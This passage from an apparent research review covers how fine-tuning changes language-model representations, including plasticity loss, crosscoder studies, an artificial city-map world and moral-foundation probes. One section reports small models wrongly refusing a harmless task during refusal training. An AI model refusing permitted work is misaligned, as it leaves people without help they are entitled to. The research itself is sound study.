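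After 64 updates on the first game, both copies learned a new version of it. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers gained 4.02 percentage points more expected reward on average (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), and it learned faster in all eight pairs. But by the 16th update on the new version, both copies had reached the same level, close to the maximum. Copies that had received no rewards in the first game learned about as fast as those with unrelated rewards, so the difference arose mainly because useful rewards sped up learning; unrelated rewards did little harm.

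The faster copies had also practised different answers, so Schulz removed that difference in a second experiment. Both copies in each pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards always followed a particular answer. On a new task, that copy's probability of answering correctly rose 8.67 points more than the other's over the first eight updates, and it was ahead in all 16 pairs.

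A test of current behaviour can miss differences in learning speed. In the first experiment, the faster learners initially did worse than their partners on two of the four answers they had to learn. Schulz suggests that inconsistent graders in post-training might similarly reduce how much rewards help later learning. If so, training on moral questions that graders disagree about could prepare a model poorly for later correction. The evidence so far comes from simple games and two small models, and training could change only part of each model.

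### How far the results reach

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extend their formula to larger models and predict that plasticity loss would begin at about 1.8 trillion training tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. These figures are consistent with the token counts in Springer and colleagues' experiments, although the two groups measured different things. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would put it past the point where plasticity loss begins if the formula holds.

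For a model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives about 80 trillion tokens. That is a long extrapolation, since such a model is more than 300 times the size of the largest one in the study. The evidence on weight decay only covers models with up to 4 billion parameters. Han and colleagues think that in very large models with long training, the benefits of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh those of plasticity.

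A model well past its onset might still learn a new concept. Each Vietnamese test ended after 5 billion tokens, so it could not show whether the slower models would have caught up with more training. Dohare and colleagues' image networks came closest to being unable to learn, but penalizing large weights prevented this.

Slower learning could still be a problem for values, because developers teach them mostly in short stages at the end of training. A higher learning rate might compensate, but Rofin and colleagues found that when models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained at higher rates had forgotten more.

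A general loss of plasticity should slow a model's learning of both Vietnamese and the concept of consent. If a model learned new languages at the normal speed but kept mistaking compliance for consent, the more likely cause would be a shortcut it had already learned or a lack of suitable examples.

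## What fine-tuning can and cannot change in a model's representations

A model that learns at a normal speed may still learn a new task badly because it builds on representations that don't suit the task. Whether fine-tuning can correct this depends on whether it creates new representations. Early studies mostly suggested that it only changes how the model uses existing ones.

### The older view

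Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in a string, usually the letter a and very rarely b (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). They then fine-tuned the models to count b, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The models kept counting a and added one to the result. A probe could still read the number of a's from their activations. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. The models learned to count b when some of the strings broke the pattern and the learning rate was higher.

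A second experiment used models that wrote short stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never trained on twists. Both models were then trained to write twists. After 30 updates, the model that had been fine-tuned to avoid them reached 56% and the other reached 31%, so the earlier fine-tuning had hidden the ability without removing it.

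In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B, an open language model, tracks which object is in which box. They traced the ability to 72 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 82%, and the same 72 heads on their own accounted for 88% to 89% of the improved performance. But when the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened the original mechanism and added to it.

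Both studies are mainly about abilities the model already had, at least in part, so they are weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning can add something the model lacks.

### Looking for new features

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for new representations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a step in a calculation. A related tool, the crosscoder, builds one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning) but not in the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning seems to have created the feature.

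A concept that seems to appear only after fine-tuning is often already in the base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models. The usual way of training a crosscoder penalises long directions, so a feature that is faint in the base model can shrink to zero. The base model may also express the same concept through a different combination of features. One of these two problems affected most of the features that had looked unique to the chat model. A better training method still found some new features in the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

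Crosscoders can also miss new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. It reports that its own method found a feature behind the new behaviour in all ten, while three earlier methods found one in only four to six.

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task. In a late layer, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between their sparse features was 0.56. The dictionary used to identify these features came from the original model, so it could show old features switching on and off but had no entries for new ones.

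Supervised fine-tuning seems to add more new features to a model than reinforcement learning does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same base models by each method on identical data. The base and trained models shared most features, but supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more gradual changes. The supervised models also tended to lose more of their earlier abilities. One base model's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

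Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model they could rebuild from its base model. They had the base model write the text. Where the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, they used its activations to identify one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and added a matching direction to the base model's activations. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about a tenth for those trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked answers. Random directions made the base model worse, so the gains depended on the learned directions. The low figure may mean that supervised fine-tuning installed new mechanisms, but Venhoff and colleagues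 acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right directions.

Some of what reinforcement learning adds is mostly presentation. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on a model's activations before, during and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, so that it could include features that emerged during training. The features that grew most were for things like line breaks and the markers around formulas. Adding them to the base model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Adding them made much less difference when format didn't count. After reinforcement learning, another model solved 29 problems that its base model had got wrong, but the base model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

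Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 reasoning features that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and clearly active by the end, and treats them as newly built. But these features may not be new, since the base model might have been able to use them on other text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a wider, unresolved dispute over whether post-training draws out existing abilities or produces new behaviour.

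No general mathematical barrier prevents fine-tuning from adding new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add them in a simple kind of network when the two layers learn at different rates. In its experiment, the output layer's learning rate was a thousand times the hidden layer's, and the new feature started close to zero. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights need not prevent learning from such a start, because the feature can turn to almost any direction while staying small, which adds little to the penalty, and the output layer can then amplify it.

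### A world of 5,175 cities

New features are of limited use if they work only on familiar cases. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this problem in an artificial world where they knew what a good representation should look like. The world has 5,175 cities at fixed points on a flat map. The model sees each city as a code, such as p_6400, and never sees its coordinates. It has to infer the cities' locations from seven kinds of geometric statement that relate them, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities.

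Yang and Park pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model on a task that pretraining had not included. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

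Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test combined cities from both groups, which the pretraining data had mixed freely. A model with one accurate map of all the cities should have been able to answer both kinds of question.

Most of the 278 models did not generalise to cross-group questions after fine-tuning. Only 62 passed an accuracy of 0.205, which Yang and Park set as the threshold for real generalisation. The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was 0.89. On cross-group questions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, even though each run was given its best score from any point in fine-tuning. Random guessing gives 0.06, and always giving the most common angle gives 0.10.

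Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would pass. Only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored at least 0.30. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the checkpoint at which each first reached the same loss, and cross-group accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. When the researchers fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in the results. They also pretrained 90 models that combined the starting weights of one seed with the data order of another. Neither the starting weights nor the data order of a successful seed reliably produced success in these new pairings, so a good result seems to depend on the combination.

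### The true map and a shuffled one

These results suggest that some models had formed better internal maps than others, but they don't prove the maps caused the difference. To test this, Yang and Park gave models the true map throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. They converted each city's real coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers and added it to the model's activations wherever the city appeared, in every layer after the first.

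Cross-group accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. But the added vectors both encoded each city's location and gave it a consistent label, which might have helped on its own. The researchers therefore trained a third set of models with the coordinates shuffled between cities, so each city still had its own fixed vector but the locations were wrong. These models reached 0.87 on the familiar kind of question and only 0.17 on cross-group questions, the same as models with no added coordinates. The cross-group benefit therefore came from the correct geometry.

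Models with the true map depended on it completely, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when the experimenters removed the coordinates at test time. The experiment shows that an accurate map is enough for good generalisation, but it does not show that ordinary training could have produced one. It also used somewhat different tasks and training settings from the main experiment, so its scores can be compared only with each other.

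### Copying a representation

Yang and Park next tried to transfer a map that a model had learned for itself. They took one of the three best models as a teacher and models that had failed the cross-group test as recipients. In the first stage, the recipient trained on ordinary pretraining text with an added loss:

L(θ) = ‖h<sub>5</sub>(x; θ) − h<sub>5</sub>(x; θ<sub>teacher</sub>)‖²

Here x is a piece of text, h<sub>5</sub> is the vector of activations after the fifth layer, and θ and θ<sub>teacher</sub> are the weights of the recipient and the teacher. The teacher's weights never changed. The loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors, so it is zero only when they match exactly. If the teacher's vector were (3, 1) and the recipient's were (1, 2), the loss would be 2² + 1² = 5. In the second stage, the recipient learned the angle task from the usual within-group examples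 while this loss kept its vectors close to the teacher's.

This method is called representation distillation. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary distillation, which trains the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The table shows cross-group accuracy for two recipients from the main experiment and for one whose pretraining kept the two groups of cities apart.

| Method | First recipient | Second recipient | Recipient with separated groups |
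|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying outputs made the recipients behave more like the teacher. The two recipients from the main experiment had agreed with the teacher on the most likely token 81% of the time, and this rose to 83% and 84%. Their predicted probabilities also became much closer to the teacher's. But models with different internal maps can give nearly the same answers to pretraining questions, so training a model to match those answers does little to change its map. Once the outputs nearly agree, hardly any error remains to change the map further, as in gradient starvation. Giving the output loss five times the weight raised cross-group accuracy only to about 0.11.

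Holding a recipient to its own pretrained representation did not work either, so restricting change does not by itself explain the benefit. Both stages were necessary. One recipient that went through the first stage and then ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.20 but fell back to 0.13. Across 274 teachers, the recipient's score also correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher itself generalised when fine-tuning limited changes to its representation.

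The transfer was only partial. The best models in the main experiment scored at least 0.40 without help, while models with the true map scored 0.90. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple measurements of the internal maps, such as how accurately a linear readout could recover the coordinates, barely predicted success.

### Groups that never met

The strongest sign of a lasting limit comes from models whose pretraining data contained no statements relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two maps with no reliable connection between them.

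Suppose a model's maps of the Americas and of the rest of the world are each accurate internally, but the second map is rotated by 40 degrees. Two lines on the second map that should point at 90 and 120 degrees point at 130 and 160 instead. The angle between them is still 30 degrees, so the model gets that question right. But if a line in the Americas correctly points at 0 degrees, the model puts the angle between it and the first of those lines at 130 degrees instead of 90. Practice on questions within either group would never reveal this mistake.

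(The real data did constrain the two maps slightly more than this. Some pretraining statements, such as those that give the distance between cities along a grid of streets, change if one map rotates.)

None of 30 fine-tuning runs on such models passed the 0.205 threshold. The researchers then supplied the missing information after pretraining by training the models on all seven kinds of statement with cities from both groups. The maps became less sharply separated but did not merge. Afterwards, none of 25 runs on the angle task passed the threshold, with scores from 0.06 to 0.19. Copying the representation of a teacher that had seen both groups together connected the maps (last column of the table), even though the angle examples still came from within each group.

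All 25 runs failed, but they used only five pretrained models, with five fine-tuning seeds each. The pretraining seed accounts for most of the variation in this world, so runs from the same model are far from independent, and the result is weaker evidence than 25 independent failures would be. In the main experiment, where the groups mixed from the start, 216 of 278 models failed. If mixing the groups later worked equally well, and the fine-tuning seed made no difference, five models would all fail with probability (216/278)<sup>5</sup>, or about 28%. The maps that stayed separate are further evidence of a limit, but a test with many more pretrained models would be more convincing.

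The late training was also short compared with pretraining, which took 656,000 steps. Even the longer fine-tuning runs took only about a tenth as many, and the learning rate peaked at a third of its pretraining value. A higher rate helped Pawlak's image networks, so a longer stage at a higher rate might join the maps.

The experiment therefore shows a limit of ordinary fine-tuning in small models, under a particular budget. The same kind of network learned a usable joint map when the groups were mixed in pretraining or when it had a good teacher to copy, so the architecture was not the obstacle. In terms of the four claims about unlearnable concepts, these models could fit the new task but did not generalise, and the experiment leaves open whether they could have learned to.

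Copying representations is also a limited remedy, because it requires a model that already has the right representation. Developers usually pretrain a large model only once, so they may have no other version that happened to learn it.

### A partial replication in language models

Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. Each has ten public versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. The researchers invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements of who lived in which city and which country each city was in. They also trained the models on questions about which country a person lived in, but only for 240 of the people. They tested the models on the same question for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Guessing would give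 an accuracy of 0.05.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the ten versions of the smaller model scored from 0.21 to 0.32, and those of the larger model from 0.30 to 0.54. The researchers took the worst version of the smaller model and copied the tenth of its twelve layers from a better version, which raised its average accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Holding the same layer close to its own original state raised it only to 0.26, so most of the gain came from the better version. Copying the second layer did no better than that control.

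In the larger model, copying one of two deep layers beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient, layer and strength. The recipients' average accuracies rose from 0.28 and 0.37 to around 0.5. The researchers chose these deeper layers and lighter settings after seeing an earlier attempt with shallower layers and stronger copying fail. As before, copying outputs made little difference.

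This result supports the claim that differences between pretrained representations affect what language models learn from fine-tuning. It does not replicate the experiment with separated groups, because the people and places were new to all the models and nobody had kept two subjects apart during pretraining. Whether a large language model can join two bodies of knowledge that it learned separately is still unknown.

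### Why passing familiar tests can hide the fault

City models that never generalised learned familiar kinds of question about as well as models that did, so a developer who tested only those kinds would have seen little wrong. The models that never generalised seem to have learned the questions by reshaping their representations to fit the examples, which is consistent with the finding by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can distort useful features. City models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse, with a correlation of −0.40.

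Yang and Park found a way to detect the problem without cross-group questions. They fine-tuned the models again with a penalty on changes to the fifth layer's activations, using each model's own recent activations as the target. Models with poor maps could no longer distort those maps to fit the task. Accuracy on familiar questions, which had been high for most models, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Under this penalty, an accuracy of 0.70 on familiar questions was a good cutoff for separating models that generalised from those that did not.

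The penalty suits the angle task because the cities don't move, so a model with a good map doesn't need to change it. But a model that lacks a concept altogether does need to change its representations. If it failed under the penalty, that would show that it couldn't learn the task with its existing representations, though it might still learn the task if they could change.

The same kind of fault could affect consent. A model might learn about consent to medical treatment from one body of text and consent to lending money from another. It could then distinguish real agreement from pressure within each subject, and pass tests on each, without linking the case of a patient who fears losing her doctor to that of an employee who lends his boss money. Complete separation is unlikely in ordinary pretraining text, which discusses pressure and freedom in many settings. However, most of the city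 models failed even when the two groups were mixed freely, so mixed text does not guarantee a shared representation. A better test than checking each subject separately would use cases that combine the two, and would keep such cases out of the fine-tuning data.

### Pretraining order and selective refusal

Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests don't want it to refuse harmless ones that look similar. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of pretraining data affects how precisely a model can learn to refuse.

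One experiment used two-layer transformers trained on a simple copying game. The model saw four strings of five symbols, each followed by an answer, and then a fifth string without one. In some sequences the answer was always the first symbol, and in others it was always the last. The model had to infer the rule from the examples. One group of models trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of sequence throughout. The other began with 90% of one kind and moved gradually to equal numbers.

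All 100 models that began with an uneven mixture learned both rules well enough to handle new strings, compared with 22 of the 100 that trained on an even mixture. The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one task, while keeping a few examples of the other task so the models would not forget it. Models from the even mixture went through a period of wrongly refusing the second task as well, which happened much less with models from the uneven mixture.

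The difference appears to come from how the models had organised the two tasks. In models from the even mixture, disabling the attention part of the second layer cut accuracy to 52% on first-symbol questions and 43% on last-symbol questions. In models that had begun mostly with last-symbol questions, it cut accuracy on first-symbol questions to 2% but left accuracy on last-symbol questions at 99%. Refusal training then built on the parts each task already used, so if both tasks used the same part, learning to refuse one also affected the other. This effect was mainly temporary, though, because most of the wrong refusals came early in refusal training.

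A second experiment used short made-up profiles of people and rules about them, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. During pretraining, some models saw a steady 40% of profiles that broke the rules. For others, the share started at 5% and ended at 80%, for about the same total. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models only on profiles that followed the rules. Afterwards, both groups almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. But when a prompt deliberately triggered a rule, the models that had seen the steady mixture were significantly more likely to break it. As in the city experiment, the usual measure of success did not detect a difference that remained from pretraining.

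To represent human values well, a model needs to connect some concepts and separate others. It should connect pressure on a patient with pressure on an employee, but keep both separate from willing agreement. Seeing clear cases of consent before confusing ones might help the model separate them, if the results from these small models carry over to large language models. Bruijns and colleagues caution that a large language model has to learn many overlapping tasks, and they did not test whether the order of its training data has the same effect.

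## Which moral distinctions models represent by the end of pretraining

The city models show that a network can finish pretraining without a representation that later learning requires. Language models have an advantage in learning moral distinctions because people praise, blame and excuse one another in much of the text the models learn to predict. Some of these distinctions appear in their representations almost as soon as pretraining begins, though it is harder to tell how deeply the models represent them.

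### The first few thousand steps

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart, of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. In one set of 240 sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and the probe had to pick out the moral sentence. This test is easy, since a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, ignoring their order and context, gets 86% right.

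In a harder set of 200 pairs, both sentences described the same action but differed by one word, which was milder than those changed in the easier set. For example, replacing "protect" with "humiliate" in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" makes the lie cruel. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tested opinions (whether food was excellent or terrible) and grammar. The onset of a distinction was the first checkpoint at which probes averaged 70% accuracy across the model's 16 layers.

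| What differs within a pair | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Onset (billions of tokens) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 2.1 | 96% |
| A positive or negative opinion | 80% | 2,000 | 4.2 | 98% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 11 | 77% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 13 | 77% |

The first 36,000 steps cover about 76 billion tokens, and the full run covered at least 2.2 trillion. Loaded words therefore became separable within the first 0.1% of pretraining, and context-dependent moral meaning became separable within the first 0.5%. The second figure is rougher because the onset ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, depending on how the pairs were split between training and testing.

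The probe succeeds earlier on distinctions that are easier to detect from the words alone, in exactly the order shown by the table's second column. The order of onsets is therefore not good evidence of a progression from simple moral ideas to complex ones. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and relies on a different test.

Each of the harder pairs changes the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. In one pair that changes the roles, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner. A probe trained on three of these four kinds of pair and tested on the fourth cannot succeed by memorising words, because the kinds share almost none of the changed words. On the finished model, such probes scored 84.8%, while the word-only classifier fell to 59.8%. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the untrained model (55%), then rose to 78% at step 5,000 and about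 82% by step 9,000. The remaining 99% of pretraining added about three points.

The model had clearly learned something general, but that may only have been which words are unpleasant. Unlike a word-only classifier, a language model represents "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" as similarly unpleasant, so a probe could transfer from one kind of pair to another without detecting what the judge did. A fairer comparison would have been with a classifier that uses word meanings but ignores context. Some of the labels are also debatable, such as the one that marks giving a last loaf of bread to a wealthy stranger as immoral.

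### Measuring how firm a distinction is

Probe accuracy on the loaded words reached 94% by step 4,000 and then hardly moved, so it says little about the rest of training. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured fragility, which is how easily random noise in the activations makes a probe fail. For each layer ℓ, the critical noise is

σ<sub>crit</sub>(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : A(f<sub>ℓ</sub>, h<sub>ℓ</sub> + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε ∼ N(0, σ²I)

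Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the layer's activations, f<sub>ℓ</sub> is the probe trained on them, and A is the probe's accuracy. The noise ε adds a random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every activation. S is a list of noise levels from 0.1 to 100. The formula picks the lowest level in S that pushes accuracy below 60%, so a low value means the distinction is fragile.

Average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, mostly because of the scale of the activations rather than any weakening of the moral distinction. Activations in the finished model are typically about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of 0.1 is nearly as large as the early activations but only a tenth the size of the late ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations at each layer and checkpoint, the average stayed roughly level, at 13.8 for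 the earlier step and 15.0 for the later one.

The scaled measure showed one difference that accuracy missed. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated maxims such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writing by Darwin. Probes scored 74% or 75% on all three, but the copy trained on maxims tolerated the least noise, at 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The gap between fables and maxims could be tiny (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.91), and each text had only one run. Since the copy trained on Darwin tolerated about as much noise as the one trained on fables, the maxims seem to have weakened the distinction more than the stories strengthened it.

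### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

The two main research efforts on moral representations take their categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first five in seven pretrained models and in the post-trained version of each. These were Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

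For each foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenes of someone violating it, and a similar number in which someone merely broke a social convention. They averaged the model's activations over each group and took the difference as the direction for that foundation. They then measured how far along this direction Reddit posts lay, comparing posts that people had labelled by foundation with non-moral control posts.

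In all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, the posts were separable by a low standard, an AUC above 0.55. AUC is the probability that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random control post, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was highest for authority, at 0.61, and lowest for loyalty, at 0.56. These figures overstate how separable the posts were, because each comes from the layer that separated them best.

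Models may represent these concepts more clearly than this suggests. The directions came from tidy scenes of about 13 words, while Reddit posts contain digressions and jokes, and subtracting averages is a crude way to build a classifier. Reblitz-Richardson's probes, which were trained and tested on sentences of the same kind, detected each foundation almost perfectly. Models thus seem to represent moral content clearly in sentences written to display it, but how clearly they do so in ordinary writing is uncertain.

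### What post-training changed

Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others. Yu and colleagues measured the gap between moral and control posts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations, and in Mistral-7B, the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five gaps shrank, by 0.09 to 0.34. The largest Llama model changed little.

These comparisons use the layer where the pretrained model did best, so a distinction that post-training only moved to another layer would count as weaker. This makes losses look larger than they are. When each model is judged at its own best layer, the post-trained Llama and Mistral models usually do better than their pretrained versions, while the post-trained Qwen2.5 models do equally well or worse.

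Post-training also made the Llama models more consistent. In the pretrained 8B model, the direction ranked moral posts below control posts in a third of the layers, the opposite of what it was built to do. After post-training, it did so in only 4% of layers.

Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires existing moral structure rather than creating it. This is consistent with their results for the five foundations, which were all detectable before post-training. They did not test for finer distinctions that pretraining might have missed, so their conclusion may not extend to those.

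### Similar directions and moral dilemmas

In OLMo-2 1B, probes for different moral foundations have distinct but somewhat similar directions, which suggests that they don't all detect only that a sentence is about morality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared six such probes and found that their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and grammaticality, averaged 0.013, or almost 90 degrees.

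This arrangement also formed early. The average similarity rose from 0.06 in the untrained model to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. A common component apparently formed first, and the foundations then became slightly less similar.

That common component may be emotion. Betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong. Tense and topic make a weak comparison because they have no obvious quality in common. Reblitz-Richardson calls this the main open question and suggests repeating the test with sentences that are emotional but not moral.

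The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. In a seven-billion-parameter model, Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 published scenes, five per foundation. The original and new directions for the same foundation had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for *different* foundations within the original dataset had an average similarity of 0.41. Some of the mismatch is noise because the second set had so few scenes, but a direction labelled "care" clearly also reflects a good deal about how its examples were written.

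Moral foundations theory separates care and fairness, which protect individuals, from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson found this division in the models. Their results differ on sanctity, which stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models but was most often paired with care in Reblitz-Richardson's. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority close together in all 14 models. That could matter in practice when the two conflict, as when an employee defies her manager to protect her colleagues.

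To study dilemmas, Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short scenarios that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. A probe learned to tell each type of dilemma from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane formed by the two foundations involved:

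share = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

If the two foundations were the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the dilemma pointed along (0.25, 0.24, 0.94), the share of the dilemma's direction lying in their plane would be 0.25² + 0.24², or about 12%. The average across the 15 types of dilemma was also about 12%, compared with about 4% for planes formed by two unrelated foundations. The two foundations usually contributed about equally, so neither seemed to dominate.

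The experiment gives little support for Reblitz-Richardson's suggestion that the other 88% represents the moral conflict itself, because the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, which they could do without representing any conflict. The dilemmas are also small stories, whereas the foundation directions came from plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson attributes part of the 88% to this difference in style. A better test would train a probe to tell dilemmas from equally story-like scenes in which only one value is at stake.

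### Whether models use these distinctions

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To address this objection, Yu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the relevant score on a moral questionnaire rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. In the 11 models tested for side effects, general knowledge scores dropped by at most 2.25 percentage points.

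Steering from authority towards care also shifted answers on a separate questionnaire about personal values. In 76% of cases, the shift was in the direction psychologists would predict. On a question about political views, answers shifted as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

Post-training also made Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as responsive to steering and the Qwen models two to four times less responsive. A moral distinction can therefore survive post-training but influence answers more or less than it did before.

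Steering is good evidence that these directions can affect what a model says about morality. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes, and rating questionnaire items is very different from deciding what to do for a user. A more direct test would be to remove a direction and check which abilities get worse. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on the seven-billion-parameter model and found that removing a foundation's direction mainly disrupted the model's handling of text about that foundation. Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as preliminary because there was no comparison with removing a random direction.

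### One theory, mostly in English

Psychologists dispute the categories behind all these results. According to the theory of dyadic morality, moral judgements are based on perceived harm, while morality as cooperation lists seven moral domains. Yu and colleagues present their separate directions as support for the view that morality has several independent parts. But they sorted the scenes into five categories before looking for directions, and Reblitz-Richardson found separate directions for six non-moral concepts just as easily. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm group the activations for moral sentences without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

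The theory also has no category for consent. Liberty comes closest, and OLMo-2 1B represented it well enough by step 3,000 for a probe to classify all 16 test sentences correctly. But distinguishing oppression from a neutral event is much easier than distinguishing a willing patient from a resigned one, and none of these experiments tested the second distinction.

All the test sentences were in English, and most of the models learned mainly from English text, which can tilt them towards the values of Western, educated societies. Yu and colleagues also tested Chinese-made models, but in English. In most of the models they tested, fairness was represented as closer to authority than to care, which they note resembles some non-Western survey samples. Their results describe English-language moral categories, and models might represent the categories of a tradition that divides morality differently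 much better or much worse.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The foundations may appear in every model because all the models were trained on much the same text. A more ambitious explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that anything that predicts the world well ends up with roughly the concepts people have. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that most high-level human concepts summarise the information about a thing that matters from a distance. To predict how long a pot of tea will stay warm, for instance, it helps to know the temperature and volume but not the position of every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, many kinds of AI system will learn similar concepts, and aligning them will be much easier.

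*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, distinguishes the general claim that many learners converge on the same abstractions from a specific mathematical theory of what those abstractions are. The theory defines natural abstractions in terms of redundant information, which is information a learner can recover from many different parts of the world. The review proves some of the theory's results but criticises its progress and its relevance to alignment.

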